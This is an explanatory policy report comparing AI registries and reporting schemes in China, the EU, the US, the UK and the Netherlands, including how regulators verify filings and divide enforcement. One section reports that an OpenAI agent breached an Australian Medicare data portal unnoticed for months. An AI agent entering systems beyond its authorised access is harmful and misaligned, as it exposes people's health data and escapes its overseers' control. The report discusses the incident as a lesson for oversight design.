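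The FRONTIER Act would apply a similar structure nationally. Its sponsors developed it as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The Commerce Department could adjust the 10^26 threshold by rule as training changes, without waiting for Congress. State attorneys general could ask to receive the incident reports. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, emphasised that the bill ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That criterion draws on Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, but the bill keeps the compute threshold they criticise.

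A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would require independent audits and might limit the computing resources that AI companies can use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A limit on computing would regulate something the current registry does not record, since the disclosure statement does not cover the developer's chips.

### Reporting how AI builds AI

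*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 26 October 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation to make developers tell the federal government how much they use AI to develop new models. The group had called for similar filings in August. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposed confidential quarterly reports, based on figures an auditor could check, that would also cover how far humans still oversee the work. Developers would have to report any material change within four business days, the time American public companies usually have to announce a major event to investors.

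Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose registered model discovers a much more efficient design. The developer uses that design to train a new model that stays below the compute threshold for registration, and the new model discovers another. Each later model could be more powerful than the last without the developer having to register any of them. Officials would learn of this from a quarterly report on automated research, even if nobody could say which model should be registered.

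Choosing the figures is the hard part. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but it could reach 99 percent while people still make every important decision. It would be more useful to know how many experiments AI systems start without a person's approval, or how often a human reviewer rejects their proposals. Developers keep such records in different ways, so the government would have to set a common method before it could compare the records. The plan also depends on the receiving office being able to protect the information, which rivals and foreign governments would badly want.

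### Registering AI agents

Hadfield's 2026 article proposes a model registry and, separately, a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents. An *agent* here is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as ordering goods, sending messages or moving money, without a person approving each step. Thousands of businesses can run agents on one model, so a supplier left with an unpaid order cannot use the model's entry to find out whose agent placed it. Similarly, a government that has approved a type of car still needs number plates to find a driver who hit a fence.

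Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) independently develop a version of this idea in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to enter a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to send it. In their scheme, a registry ties each agent to an identified person or company. The agent also carries legal terms that software can check whenever the agent acts, and the responsible party can revoke its authority.

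Such a registry would work best where the other party to a transaction can require registration. A bank could refuse instructions from any agent without a valid entry, just as buyer verification would have customers refuse unregistered models. The registry would do little about an agent that breaks into a system, because the agent would bypass any registration check. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that participants outside the framework limit it, and they leave testing their design to later work.

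A country might have 20 frontier developers and a few hundred large models, but a single company could start a million agents in an afternoon, and some agents can create others, so registering each agent by hand would be impossible. A workable law would probably register the business that runs the agents and let its software issue their identifiers, with stricter requirements for agents that can sign contracts or spend large sums.

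### Which unit suits which purpose

A government that wants to know whom to call after an incident, or whose security to inspect, needs to register companies. A registry of models adds little for these purposes and goes out of date faster. The company is also the right unit to register for risks that arise inside a laboratory, including the theft of methods and automated research.

To trace one fault across several fields, regulators need a registry that lists models. If a hospital, a bank and a grid operator all had trouble with long documents, a list of companies would not show whether they were using the same model, because a large developer may offer dozens. Each model would therefore need a public identifier that the developer assigns and the customer records.

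Uses are the right thing to register when the harm depends on the setting, as with a tool that diagnoses patients, and the EU registers some high-risk systems on this basis. But one model can have thousands of uses, and a broad definition would include trivial ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan read a 2025 Texas bill on AI in important decisions as plausibly covering a small business that advertises a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. That bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments, which are much more work than a registration form, but even a short form for every such use would waste time. Sector regulators can choose the few uses in their fields that are worth recording.

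A sensible registry would apply its main threshold to the company and require the company to list its models. The developer could decide where one model ends and another begins, provided that everything it sells or uses extensively has an entry. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest this method for documents that describe how a model should behave. A separate, lower threshold for models trained on dangerous biological or chemical data would cover some of the small developers that a spending test leaves out. Most distilled general-purpose models and foreign open-weight models would still be unregistered, and a registry is probably the wrong tool for finding them.

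### What evidence would settle the choice

Researchers could check which triggers would have covered each model before it contributed to a serious incident or showed a dangerous ability in a credible test. If nearly all of these models came from companies that spend more than $1 billion a year, the company trigger is good enough. If many came from small groups or were downloaded models, lawmakers would need a trigger based on data or abilities, despite the bad incentives it would create.

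How long developers with smaller budgets take to catch up matters just as much. Testers could record when a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability and when a model costing less than $100 million first matches it. A gap of three years would give officials time to learn from the large companies and prepare, but if the gap were six months, a registry of large companies would provide little more than a short warning.

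An agency could test a compute threshold more directly by giving two auditors the same training records from several developers and asking each to calculate the total number of operations. If their answers differ by a few percent, the problems of definition are manageable for most models. But if one auditor puts a model at 8 × 10^25 and the other at 2 × 10^26, the threshold is too vague for the agency to tell who has broken the law.

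## Do AI registries show governments what they need to know?

Several governments already collect records of AI systems. In the earlier example of a developer that sells one model to a hospital, a bank and a grid operator, a useful record would show who is responsible for the model, what it can do, which organisations depend on it and what has gone wrong. Most existing schemes identify the company but collect much less of the other information.

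| Scheme | Who files | What they file | Do officials check it before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's algorithm filing, since 2022 | Providers of algorithms that could sway or mobilise the public | Company, algorithm and product details, and a security self-assessment | Mostly a formality |
| China's generative AI filing, since 2023 | Providers of generative AI to the public | The same, plus labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions | Yes, by testing the model |
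| EU database of high-risk systems | Makers of systems for listed uses, and public bodies that use them | Contacts, purpose and instructions for use | No |
| EU notification of large models | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | No |
| US reporting duty, 2023 to 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters | Training plans, security, ownership of the weights and test results | No |
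| UK transparency records | Central government departments and some other public bodies | How a tool works and what it is for | No |

### China's two filings

China has by far the most experience with AI registries. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs two filing procedures. Four agencies issued the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, and seven issued the 2023 rules on generative AI, but the CAC enforces both. The text of the 2023 rules repeats the earlier filing duty almost word for word. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that officials nevertheless built a second, much heavier procedure.

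According to a guide by the law firm Fangda Partners, companies in China send the algorithm filing to the central Cyberspace Administration of China and the generative AI filing to its provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). A generative product needs both filings.

Both duties apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", terms the rules do not define. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the duty covers every AI service open to the public, including foreign ones. A hospital chatbot that answers patients' questions would therefore need a filing. Because the Chinese system selects services by their influence over the public, a tool that only advises staff in a grid control room probably would not need one, although a mistake there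 could do more damage.

The number of generative AI filings has grown quickly:

| Date | Services that completed filing | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | no figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 filings come from Cui (2025), *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. The 2025 filings figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Subtracting the 330 new registrations in 2025 from the total gives the 105 for 2024. The latest totals are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

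Researchers who also count the older algorithm filings get much larger totals. Pi and colleagues found 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. A figure for the size of "China's AI registry" is therefore ambiguous unless readers know which filings it includes.

The registration rules in the right-hand column of the table could help officials trace faults. A company that builds an app by calling someone else's filed model registers with the local office instead of repeating the full filing, and it must show users the model's name and its filing or launch number. If a filed model turned out to ignore the last pages of long documents, officials could in principle find the registered apps that use it. No Western scheme described here offers that link. The display rule also gives business customers something to check, much like the buyer verification that American proponents want.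 Pi and colleagues report that some Chinese app stores already require an algorithm filing number before they list a new app.

### What the public sees and what officials receive

Outsiders could learn almost nothing from the first public entries in China's algorithm registry, published in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, read the first 30, which included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page of short answers. The social network Weibo, for example, gave a formula for its list of trending searches that an outsider could have guessed. It added search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, then multiplied the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient".

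Sheehan and Du then examined the manual that companies use to file, and found that officials receive considerably more. A company has to name each data set it used for training, whether open-source or its own, and say where the data came from. It also has to declare whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. The manual did not show what the assessment must contain. It also did not require companies to submit their code, although some observers had assumed that the state would get direct access to it.

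The CAC has since supplied separate self-assessment templates for seven types of algorithm. Companies with ranking algorithms answer questions mainly about bias, manipulation and users' control over what they see, while companies with chatbots answer questions about national security, misinformation and harmful output. Companies also report how many people use the product each month. Pi and colleagues consider this structure sophisticated but doubt that the authorities can fully verify what companies submit.

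Sheehan and Du cite a report of an early meeting at which ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China. A regulator that needs such explanations can collect a list of data sets without being able to tell whether it is complete. Four years of filings may have improved the officials' understanding, as supporters of registration would predict, but no published study measures whether they have.

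The public part also used to be hard to search, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released entries in batches as Word documents. On 9 November 2026, the CAC replaced the old algorithm portal with one system for generative AI, algorithms, synthetic media and blockchain services (CAC, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告*, 2026). The public can now look up an entry by company, filing name or number, according to IT之家's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线* (2026).

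### When filing works as approval

Scholars of Chinese AI policy have disagreed about whether China's generative AI filing is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan concluded that regulators did not accept a filing until the model satisfied them. Loesel's warning that a registry can turn into a licensing system is based on the same practice.

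Bit Wise's interviews mostly support Sheehan on models open to the public. A company submits its self-assessment, service agreement, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives provincial officials accounts to try the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. One lawyer said that companies can't really fail and just keep repeating the process. The older algorithm filing, by contrast, was largely a formality.

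The time filing takes also suggests that officials do more than check a form for gaps. Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that they had cut the average to two months by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). The generative AI filing is in effect an approval, since the service has to wait for an official decision. The lighter route for apps that call a filed model is closer to true registration.

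Approval makes the public record less informative, because the CAC publishes only successful filings and outsiders cannot see which models officials held back or why. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, about 45 percent of them registered. The rest were not necessarily refused, since 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have meant to release them. Without a list of refusals or pending cases, outsiders cannot tell whether models are unregistered because the regulator is strict or because their developers never applied.

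Testing gives officials direct experience of the model, which a form cannot. They can compare a company's description of its chatbot with the chatbot's own answers. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the tests concentrate on content security, especially what the model will say about politics. A tester who asks hundreds of politically sensitive questions will learn a lot about what the model refuses to answer, but nothing about whether it drops a page of debts from a loan file. There is also no sign in the interviews that officials checked whether the model would help with weapons or could escape control, though they could use the same test accounts to do so.

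### What the Chinese records revealed

Even thin entries have been useful to people who study the industry. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a consultancy's analysis of the entries up to April 2025, found 3,739 generative tools. About 22 percent belonged to organisations with ties to the state and 0.5 percent to foreign companies. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* used the records to argue that private companies, rather than the state, drive development. Governments outside China have no comparable list of the AI services open to their citizens.

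The records were much worse at showing which companies mattered. DeepSeek's first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before the model that made the company famous. Anyone could have found the name there, but nothing in the entry set it apart from thousands of others. Counting entries would have pointed to the wrong companies, since Trivium attributes 66 to Alibaba and its affiliates, 37 to the games and internet company NetEase and only three to DeepSeek. Trivium also suspects that most of the 971 tools described as "large models" are lightly adapted copies of a few well-known ones.

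Officials may have known more, since they had DeepSeek's full filing. But a registry that lists only a company's name, a product's purpose and a date doesn't show how capable a model is. To judge that, the office needs the model's training compute, test results or its own trials.

Sector regulators would also have difficulty finding the tools in their field, because the public entries have no standard label for field. Trivium had a DeepSeek model assign one to each entry, then checked a sample of 500. Trivium counted 203 health tools and 132 finance tools this way. A medical regulator could start from such a list, but it would be relying on an AI model's reading of very brief descriptions.

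Government payments can also distort the counts. Several local governments pay companies for successful filings, and Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. This gives a company with one system and several apps a reason to file several times, so the number of entries grows partly because of these payments and partly because of growth in AI.

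The entries may also be out of date. Companies must report changes to their filed information within 10 working days. Yet in September and October 2026, when roughly 1,100 services had completed the generative AI filing, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced a change to only one. Developers alter their models far more often than that. Either most alterations don't count as changes to the filed information, or companies don't report them, or the CAC leaves them out of its notices. In each case, readers of the public list can't tell whether the model officials tested is the one now in use.

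The registry also cannot, by itself, find developers who don't register. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI misuse, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), several times the number of services and applications in the generative AI lists. Inspectors therefore need other ways to find violations, though the total does not show how many products evaded registration, because it combines products that were never filed with filed products that contained forbidden content.

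### Did later Chinese rules draw on the filings?

China's later AI rules reused the registration procedure. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the country's first two regulations on algorithms created and then amended the registry, which became central to its AI governance. The 2023 rules applied the same procedure to chatbots. A national standard that took effect in 2025 set detailed security requirements, and officials now judge large-model filings against it.

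In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued measures on AI that imitates a human companion. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that the measures impose security duties from a service's launch to its closure. They took effect in July, and by the end of October one such service had appeared among the completed filings. The authorities also brought AI that runs on phones into the filing system, and in July they announced filings for Apple Intelligence and six similar services (网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026)).

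So each new rule could rely on an existing portal, existing staff and companies that already knew how to file. Sheehan and Du had predicted this in 2022, when they called the registry scaffolding for further demands. American supporters, however, expect officials to read the filings, notice a problem and write a better rule because of it. None of these accounts identifies a Chinese rule whose content came from a pattern in the filings. Anyone with a phone could already see companion chatbots and synthetic media, so the CAC would hardly have needed a registry to notice them.

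### The European database and notifications

The EU's AI Act has separate schemes for uses and models. Under Article 49, a company that makes a system for a listed high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, must register itself and the system in a database before putting it on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Under Article 71, the European Commission is responsible for the database, and most of it is public. Each entry gives contact details, the system's purpose, a brief account of its inputs and logic, and its instructions for use. Convergence Analysis expected the database to serve mainly as a contact directory alongside the Act's much more extensive duties.

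The database would cover the three customers of the same model unevenly. A tool that assesses individual borrowers' creditworthiness belongs on the public list. Its maker registers it, but a private bank that uses it does not. A safety tool for running an electricity grid goes into a national register instead, because the Act keeps critical infrastructure out of the EU-wide one. If the hospital's tool is a medical device, the Act can treat it as high-risk under its rules for regulated products, and Article 49's registration requirement does not cover systems classified that way.

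Even if all three tools appeared together, an official could not tell from the required entries that they shared a model. The Act requires the product's trade name but not the name of the general-purpose model underneath, which China's rule for apps does require. Adding one line to the form would fix this.

Some of the most informative entries may come from companies that think the high-risk rules don't apply to them. A company can decide that its system, although designed for a listed use, poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow preparatory task, but the company must still register. Officials can then look for companies that have applied the exemption too broadly. Without those entries, they would have to find the systems some other way.

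The Commission proposed to abolish this duty in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states kept it in the deal they reached in May 2026. The same deal postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. At the end of 2026, the EU has a design for a database but no experience of a full one, so it is too early to judge whether the database works.

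The second scheme has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, or once the developer knows that it will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission can receive a notification before the model exists. The filing McKernon and colleagues propose could come much later, because it is due only before public release.

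A developer may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, which gives the Commission a reason to examine the model's particular features rather than just file the form. Under the Act, the Commission must also publish a list of the models that do pose such a risk. But a notification contains no information about a bank or hospital that later builds on the model, and no required field links the notification to the product entries in the other database.

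### The American reporting duty

President Biden's order of October 2023 came closest to what Hadfield and colleagues had asked for that summer. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, who owned and held the weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second also had to report, as Convergence Analysis sets out.

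The rule on clusters was a useful addition because it covered machines as well as models. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under 12 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity, so a month is more realistic. If officials had known where such clusters were, they would have had a short list of places where someone could train a model above the threshold, and could have asked each owner who was using the cluster.

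The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024, and that September it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports covering the work a company planned for the next six months. Officials could have sent follow-up questions, which matters because they can rarely tell from a first filing what else to ask. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

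The filings were confidential, and the department published neither the answers to its survey nor an account of what it had learned, so the only national attempt in the United States provides almost no evidence for or against registration. The order also ended the month before xAI released Grok 3, one of the first models above the threshold. A duty to report plans might have covered Grok 3's training, but officials never had the chance to follow a generation of models above the threshold from plan to release.

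A registry that rests on an executive order can be abolished in a day, and what its staff were beginning to understand can be lost with it. If officials are to learn from each generation of models, the office has to last through several of them, which is a reason to establish it by statute. It is also a reason to publish at least the number of filings and the broad subjects of the questions officials asked, so that a later government can judge whether the work was worth continuing.

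### Registers of governments' own AI

Governments have also tried to list the AI they use themselves. These registers seldom cover frontier developers, but they show whether organisations file full and accurate entries when they have few commercial secrets to protect.

In Britain, central government departments have had to publish transparency records since February 2024. The register listed fewer than ten tools in 2022, when it was voluntary, and about 80 by 2025. The records are much fuller than China's public entries. Departments explain what each tool does and how it works, what they have done to assess its impact and how they limit the risks. Readers can search the records by organisation, function or stage of use, sign up for alerts and send comments.

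However, nobody in government reviews a record before publication, and a department that files nothing faces no penalty. Each department also decides which changes are large enough to require an update. Pi and colleagues describe a system of self-declaration that relies on outsiders to find mistakes, and campaigners have used the records to investigate how government uses algorithms. This outside scrutiny can improve existing records, but it is a poor way to discover missing ones, and 80 records seems a small number for a central government as large as Britain's.

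A register can omit most of the AI systems that public bodies use. The Dutch algorithm register is public and searchable, but voluntary. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public bodies what AI they used and counted 433 systems, of which only about 5 percent were in the register.

American federal agencies have to publish inventories of their AI. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five gave complete information about every use. The other 15 left gaps or made errors, and some listed projects that they later decided were not AI.

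Private developers might do better than this because most proposals would fine them for failing to file, but they also have more to hide and might do worse. The audits show the value of checking a registry against a second list. The Dutch auditors could measure the gap only because they asked for the information themselves. A registry of models would need the same kind of check, perhaps a yearly comparison of its entries with the customer lists of cloud companies and the model suppliers that hospitals and banks name.

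### Checking what a developer has filed

An agency needs auditors or insiders to discover that a developer has filed something false, as Guha and colleagues warned. Some kinds of statements are harder to check than others.

Statements about a model's present behaviour are the easiest to check. If a developer files a test showing that its model refuses to help with malware, an official with an account can repeat the test. China's provincial offices already check political content this way. The official still has to confirm that the test account uses the same model as customers do. A developer could supply a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, but an official who can only send the model questions cannot compute the fingerprint independently.

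Size and compute take more work. An official can take the figures that McKernon and colleagues would require for parameters, training data and compute, and compare them using the rule that compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. They need not match exactly, because the design allows errors of 10 percent in parameters and compute and 5 percent in the data. If all the errors happen to pull apart, the product of the first two figures can exceed the reported compute by 28 percent in an honest filing:

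(1.10 × 1.05) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.28

Only larger gaps would justify a question. The official would also have to ask separately about compute used in later training.

A developer that falsified its figures consistently would pass this check. Suppose a model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, just above the American threshold. If the developer understates the training data by a fifth and reports 8.8 × 10^25 operations, the model appears to fall below the threshold, and the three figures still agree with one another.

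To find the lie, the official needs a record that the developer did not write. Suppose the developer rented 20,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 8 × 10^18 in total. The true run would have taken about 159 days, and the reported one 127. A cloud company's bill would show the extra month. The developer could still attribute that month to failed runs or other experiments, but it would have to produce the logs for them.

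Statements about training data are the hardest to verify. If a developer declares that it left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, no simple test of the finished model can prove it, because a model trained on such data may show no sign of it in its answers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of the technical tools that regulators lack, treats verifying training data and compute use as unsolved research problems.

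Researchers have proposed a promising way to check a developer's account of its training data. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, together with the exact data used between them. An inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats that training and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the account is false, the two will usually differ. But the inspector has to see the weights and the data, the two things developers guard most closely. Repeating even 1 percent of a 10^26-operation run takes 10^24 operations, and even an honest repetition won't match perfectly because chips differ slightly. The developer could also have trained the model on something else after the last saved copy.

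Filing is still useful, because the prospect of prosecution for a false statement will keep many companies honest. But an office that wants to act on an entry, for instance by telling an energy regulator that a model is safe to use in a control room, should rely on what its own staff have tested and label everything else as the developer's claim.

### What a registry would have missed in Australia

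The OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal, which the government learned of only months later, shows the limits of even an accurate registry. If Australia had already required every large developer to register, and OpenAI had filed a perfect entry, officials would have had a name, an emergency contact, a description of the model and its test results. The entry would have stayed accurate after the breach without any mention of it, so officials would not have learned of the breach from the registry.

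The government lacked a record of which agent entered the portal, when, on whose instructions, and what it read or changed. Registries of models hold facts that stay roughly the same for months, but an agent can break into a system and leave within minutes. The traces are in the logs of the developer and the portal. Officials might have learned from a registry that the model was good at finding security holes, which would have been a reason to strengthen the portal in advance, but they could not have learned from it that an agent had used one.

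The people who run a portal may see unusual traffic without knowing that it comes from an AI agent, or whose agent it is. Blycha and colleagues also believe that most organisations now have unapproved agents at work inside them, often without the directors' knowledge. If so, a registry could list every model correctly while the organisations that use them could not say which agents they were running.

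A duty to report incidents, such as New York's 72-hour rule, fits this problem better. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, so the duty depends on how well the developer monitors its own agents. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

Once a report arrived, Australian officials could have used the model's registry entry to look up whom to call, whether other agencies relied on the same model, and whether the developer had known of similar behaviour in tests. The entry would have shown which other agencies relied on the model only if it listed government customers, and the American proposals make that list optional.

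## How a central registry and sector regulators can divide the work

When one model serves a hospital, a bank and a grid operator, no single agency has all the facts it needs to deal with a fault. A government can set up a registry that only supplies information to other agencies. It can make a central authority responsible for models and leave their uses to sector regulators. Or it can have each sector regulator keep its own register of the technology companies that firms in its field depend on.

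| Task | Registry that only informs | Central authority for models | Sector registers of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects facts | Registry, from developers | Central authority, from developers; sector regulators, from product makers and users | Sector regulator, from the firms it supervises |
| Sets rules | Sector regulators | Central authority for models, sector regulators for uses | Sector regulator |
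| Investigates | Sector regulators, with the registry's help | Central authority for the model, sector regulators for the product | Sector regulator, which may also question important suppliers |
| Acts first in an emergency | The customer or its regulator, after a warning | Sector regulator for one product, central authority for the whole model | The customer, then its regulator |

Hadfield's proposal is close to the first arrangement, except for the off-switch. An office that can suspend a model may act before any sector regulator does. Without that power, registry staff can only warn other agencies in an emergency, so they need to know which ones to call.

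The EU is a good place to study the other two arrangements because it uses both. Its AI Act divides enforcement between a central office and national regulators, and its financial supervisors keep separate registers of technology suppliers.

### Who enforces the EU AI Act

The European Commission alone enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through a department called the AI Office. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents from a developer, test a model, and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Developers don't need the Office's approval to release a model.

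National *market surveillance authorities* are responsible for most products built on these models. These agencies check goods that are already on sale, such as toys and lifts, and can order a recall. Every EU country has to name at least one for AI, and several were late.

The Act uses existing regulators where it can. If the hospital's tool is a medical device, the country's device regulator normally enforces the AI rules too. The body that already assesses the device, often a government-authorised private testing organisation, checks the AI requirements in the same procedure. The national financial supervisor normally enforces the rules for a bank's lending tool. For a tool that protects the safety of an electricity grid, the country chooses which authority enforces them.

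The hospital, the bank and the grid operator could therefore deal with three different regulators, while the AI Office supervises the model underneath. It also matters who built the tool:

| Tool | The model's developer built it | The customer or another firm built it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device that summarises patient records | Device regulator | Device regulator |
| Tool that judges borrowers' creditworthiness | AI Office for the developer, financial supervisor for the bank | Financial supervisor |
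| Safety tool for an electricity grid | National authority | National authority |
| Ordinary office chatbot | AI Office for the developer, national authority for the customer | National authority |

For the lending tools in the creditworthiness row, the law leaves supervision to financial supervisors if a financial institution provides the tool. If an AI developer builds such a tool on its own model and sells it to a bank, the AI Office supervises the developer, but the financial supervisor still oversees how the bank uses the tool. An unfair loan rejection could come from the tool's design or from the bank's settings, and the two agencies would have to work together to determine which.

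### What the Digital Omnibus moved

The boundaries in that table come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final form of the Digital Omnibus that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The AI Office's new powers began on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes.

The original Act already let the AI Office supervise a product if the same company had made both the product and its model, so that two agencies would not examine one company's work separately. *Digital omnibus on AI*, the law firm CMS's account of the Commission's proposal, described a plan to make the Office an enforcement hub for such products and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

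The final law does this and makes the Office's power exclusive. A national authority can no longer open its own case under the Act against the developer of such a product. The law also treats companies in the same corporate group as one, so a developer can't choose its regulator by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell the chatbot.

The division of powers was one of five political issues still open in April 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary of the final law, national authorities keep responsibility in certain cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervision. These cases cover critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, regulated products such as medical devices, and systems that financial institutions, police forces or border agencies provide themselves.

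A factory robot with AI safety features used to fall under both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. The Omnibus moves machinery in the opposite direction, leaving it almost entirely to machinery law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements there by August 2028. The Parliament had proposed this for every product law in the group, including those on medical devices, but the final text moved only machinery. For the other products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing law already gives equal protection, so that makers can skip the duplicate AI rule.

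The grid operator's tools face the Act's strict rules only if they are safety components, and the Omnibus also narrows that term. Under the new wording, a tool whose sole purpose is to assist users or improve performance has no safety function. Demand forecasting tools would probably fall outside the strict rules. Tools that advise control-room staff are harder to classify, because a component still counts if its failure endangers people or property.

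The Omnibus thus centralised oversight where one company controls both the model and the product, and left more to sector law where a regulator already knew the product well. This is sensible, but it gives the AI Office much more work. The law requires the EU to provide "adequate resources" but doesn't set a budget or staffing level. The Office can recover the costs of an investigation from a company that broke the rules, but it must first hire enough people to investigate.

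### How the agencies get documents from each other

Suppose the device regulator is investigating the hospital's tool and needs the developer's tests on long documents. It first asks the tool's maker, which may not have them. If the regulator has made every appropriate effort and still can't finish the investigation, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This rule is the closest the Act comes to the service a registry would provide, but the regulator can use it only after its own efforts have failed.

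If the AI Office has exclusive power over the product, however, a national authority that suspects a violation must explain its reasons and ask the Office to act. The Office then has up to four months to announce whether it will take the case, which is a long wait if the product may be harming people. The national authority can still deal with customers in the meantime, because the Office's exclusive power covers a customer only if that customer also made the product or belongs to the same group as the maker.

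The Office must also send the national authority in the developer's home country a copy of any request for information, and notify that authority before an inspection. It must tell a country's authority before it removes a product from that country's market.

Incident reports follow a less sensible route. For high-risk products under its exclusive power, the Office receives the reports and must promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Suppose an American developer has its representative in Ireland, and its hiring tool unlawfully screens out applicants in Spain. Under this duty, the Office must tell the Irish authority but not the Spanish one, which has more use for the warning. The Office can still tell Spain, and probably would, but lawmakers could easily have required it to.

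The Omnibus also changed how equality bodies and other agencies that protect fundamental rights obtain AI documentation. Under the original Act they could request it themselves. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which gets the documents from the company if necessary and passes them on "without undue delay". This spares companies some duplicate requests, but it adds a step for the agencies and sets no fixed deadline. The agencies keep any powers they have under other laws.

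Another clause may be the biggest obstacle to sharing. When the AI Office investigates a developer's own product, it can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. Read literally, this could stop an energy regulator from basing an order under electricity law on the Office's findings. Companies have good reason to want such limits, since they hand over trade secrets for one purpose and don't want them shared across government, so a safety exception would be better than a general permission to share.

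### How financial supervisors track technology suppliers

Before generative AI, banks faced a similar problem because thousands of financial firms depended on a few cloud companies. The EU responded with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA requires every bank, insurer and investment firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services, and supervisors collect the registers.

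This reverses the usual design of an AI registry, because customers submit the entries. A bank's register names its suppliers and the work they do for it. Supervisors who combine all the registers can see which suppliers' failure could disrupt much of the financial system.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how ESMA, the EU agency for securities markets, and its counterparts for banking and insurance used this information. They collected the registers, then worked with national supervisors to assess each supplier's importance, the functions it supported and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers that looked critical could contest the finding before the agencies made a final decision.

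In November 2025 the agencies designated 19 companies as critical suppliers. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Bloomberg, IBM, SAP and the telephone company Orange. The agencies went from a new law to this list in ten months, mostly using information that financial firms already had in their contracts.

Each designated company gets a *lead overseer* from one of the three agencies. The overseer can demand information, inspect the company and recommend changes. It can fine the company for refusing to cooperate, but it can't force the company to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order their banks to suspend or stop using the service, which works through the company's customers, as buyer verification does.

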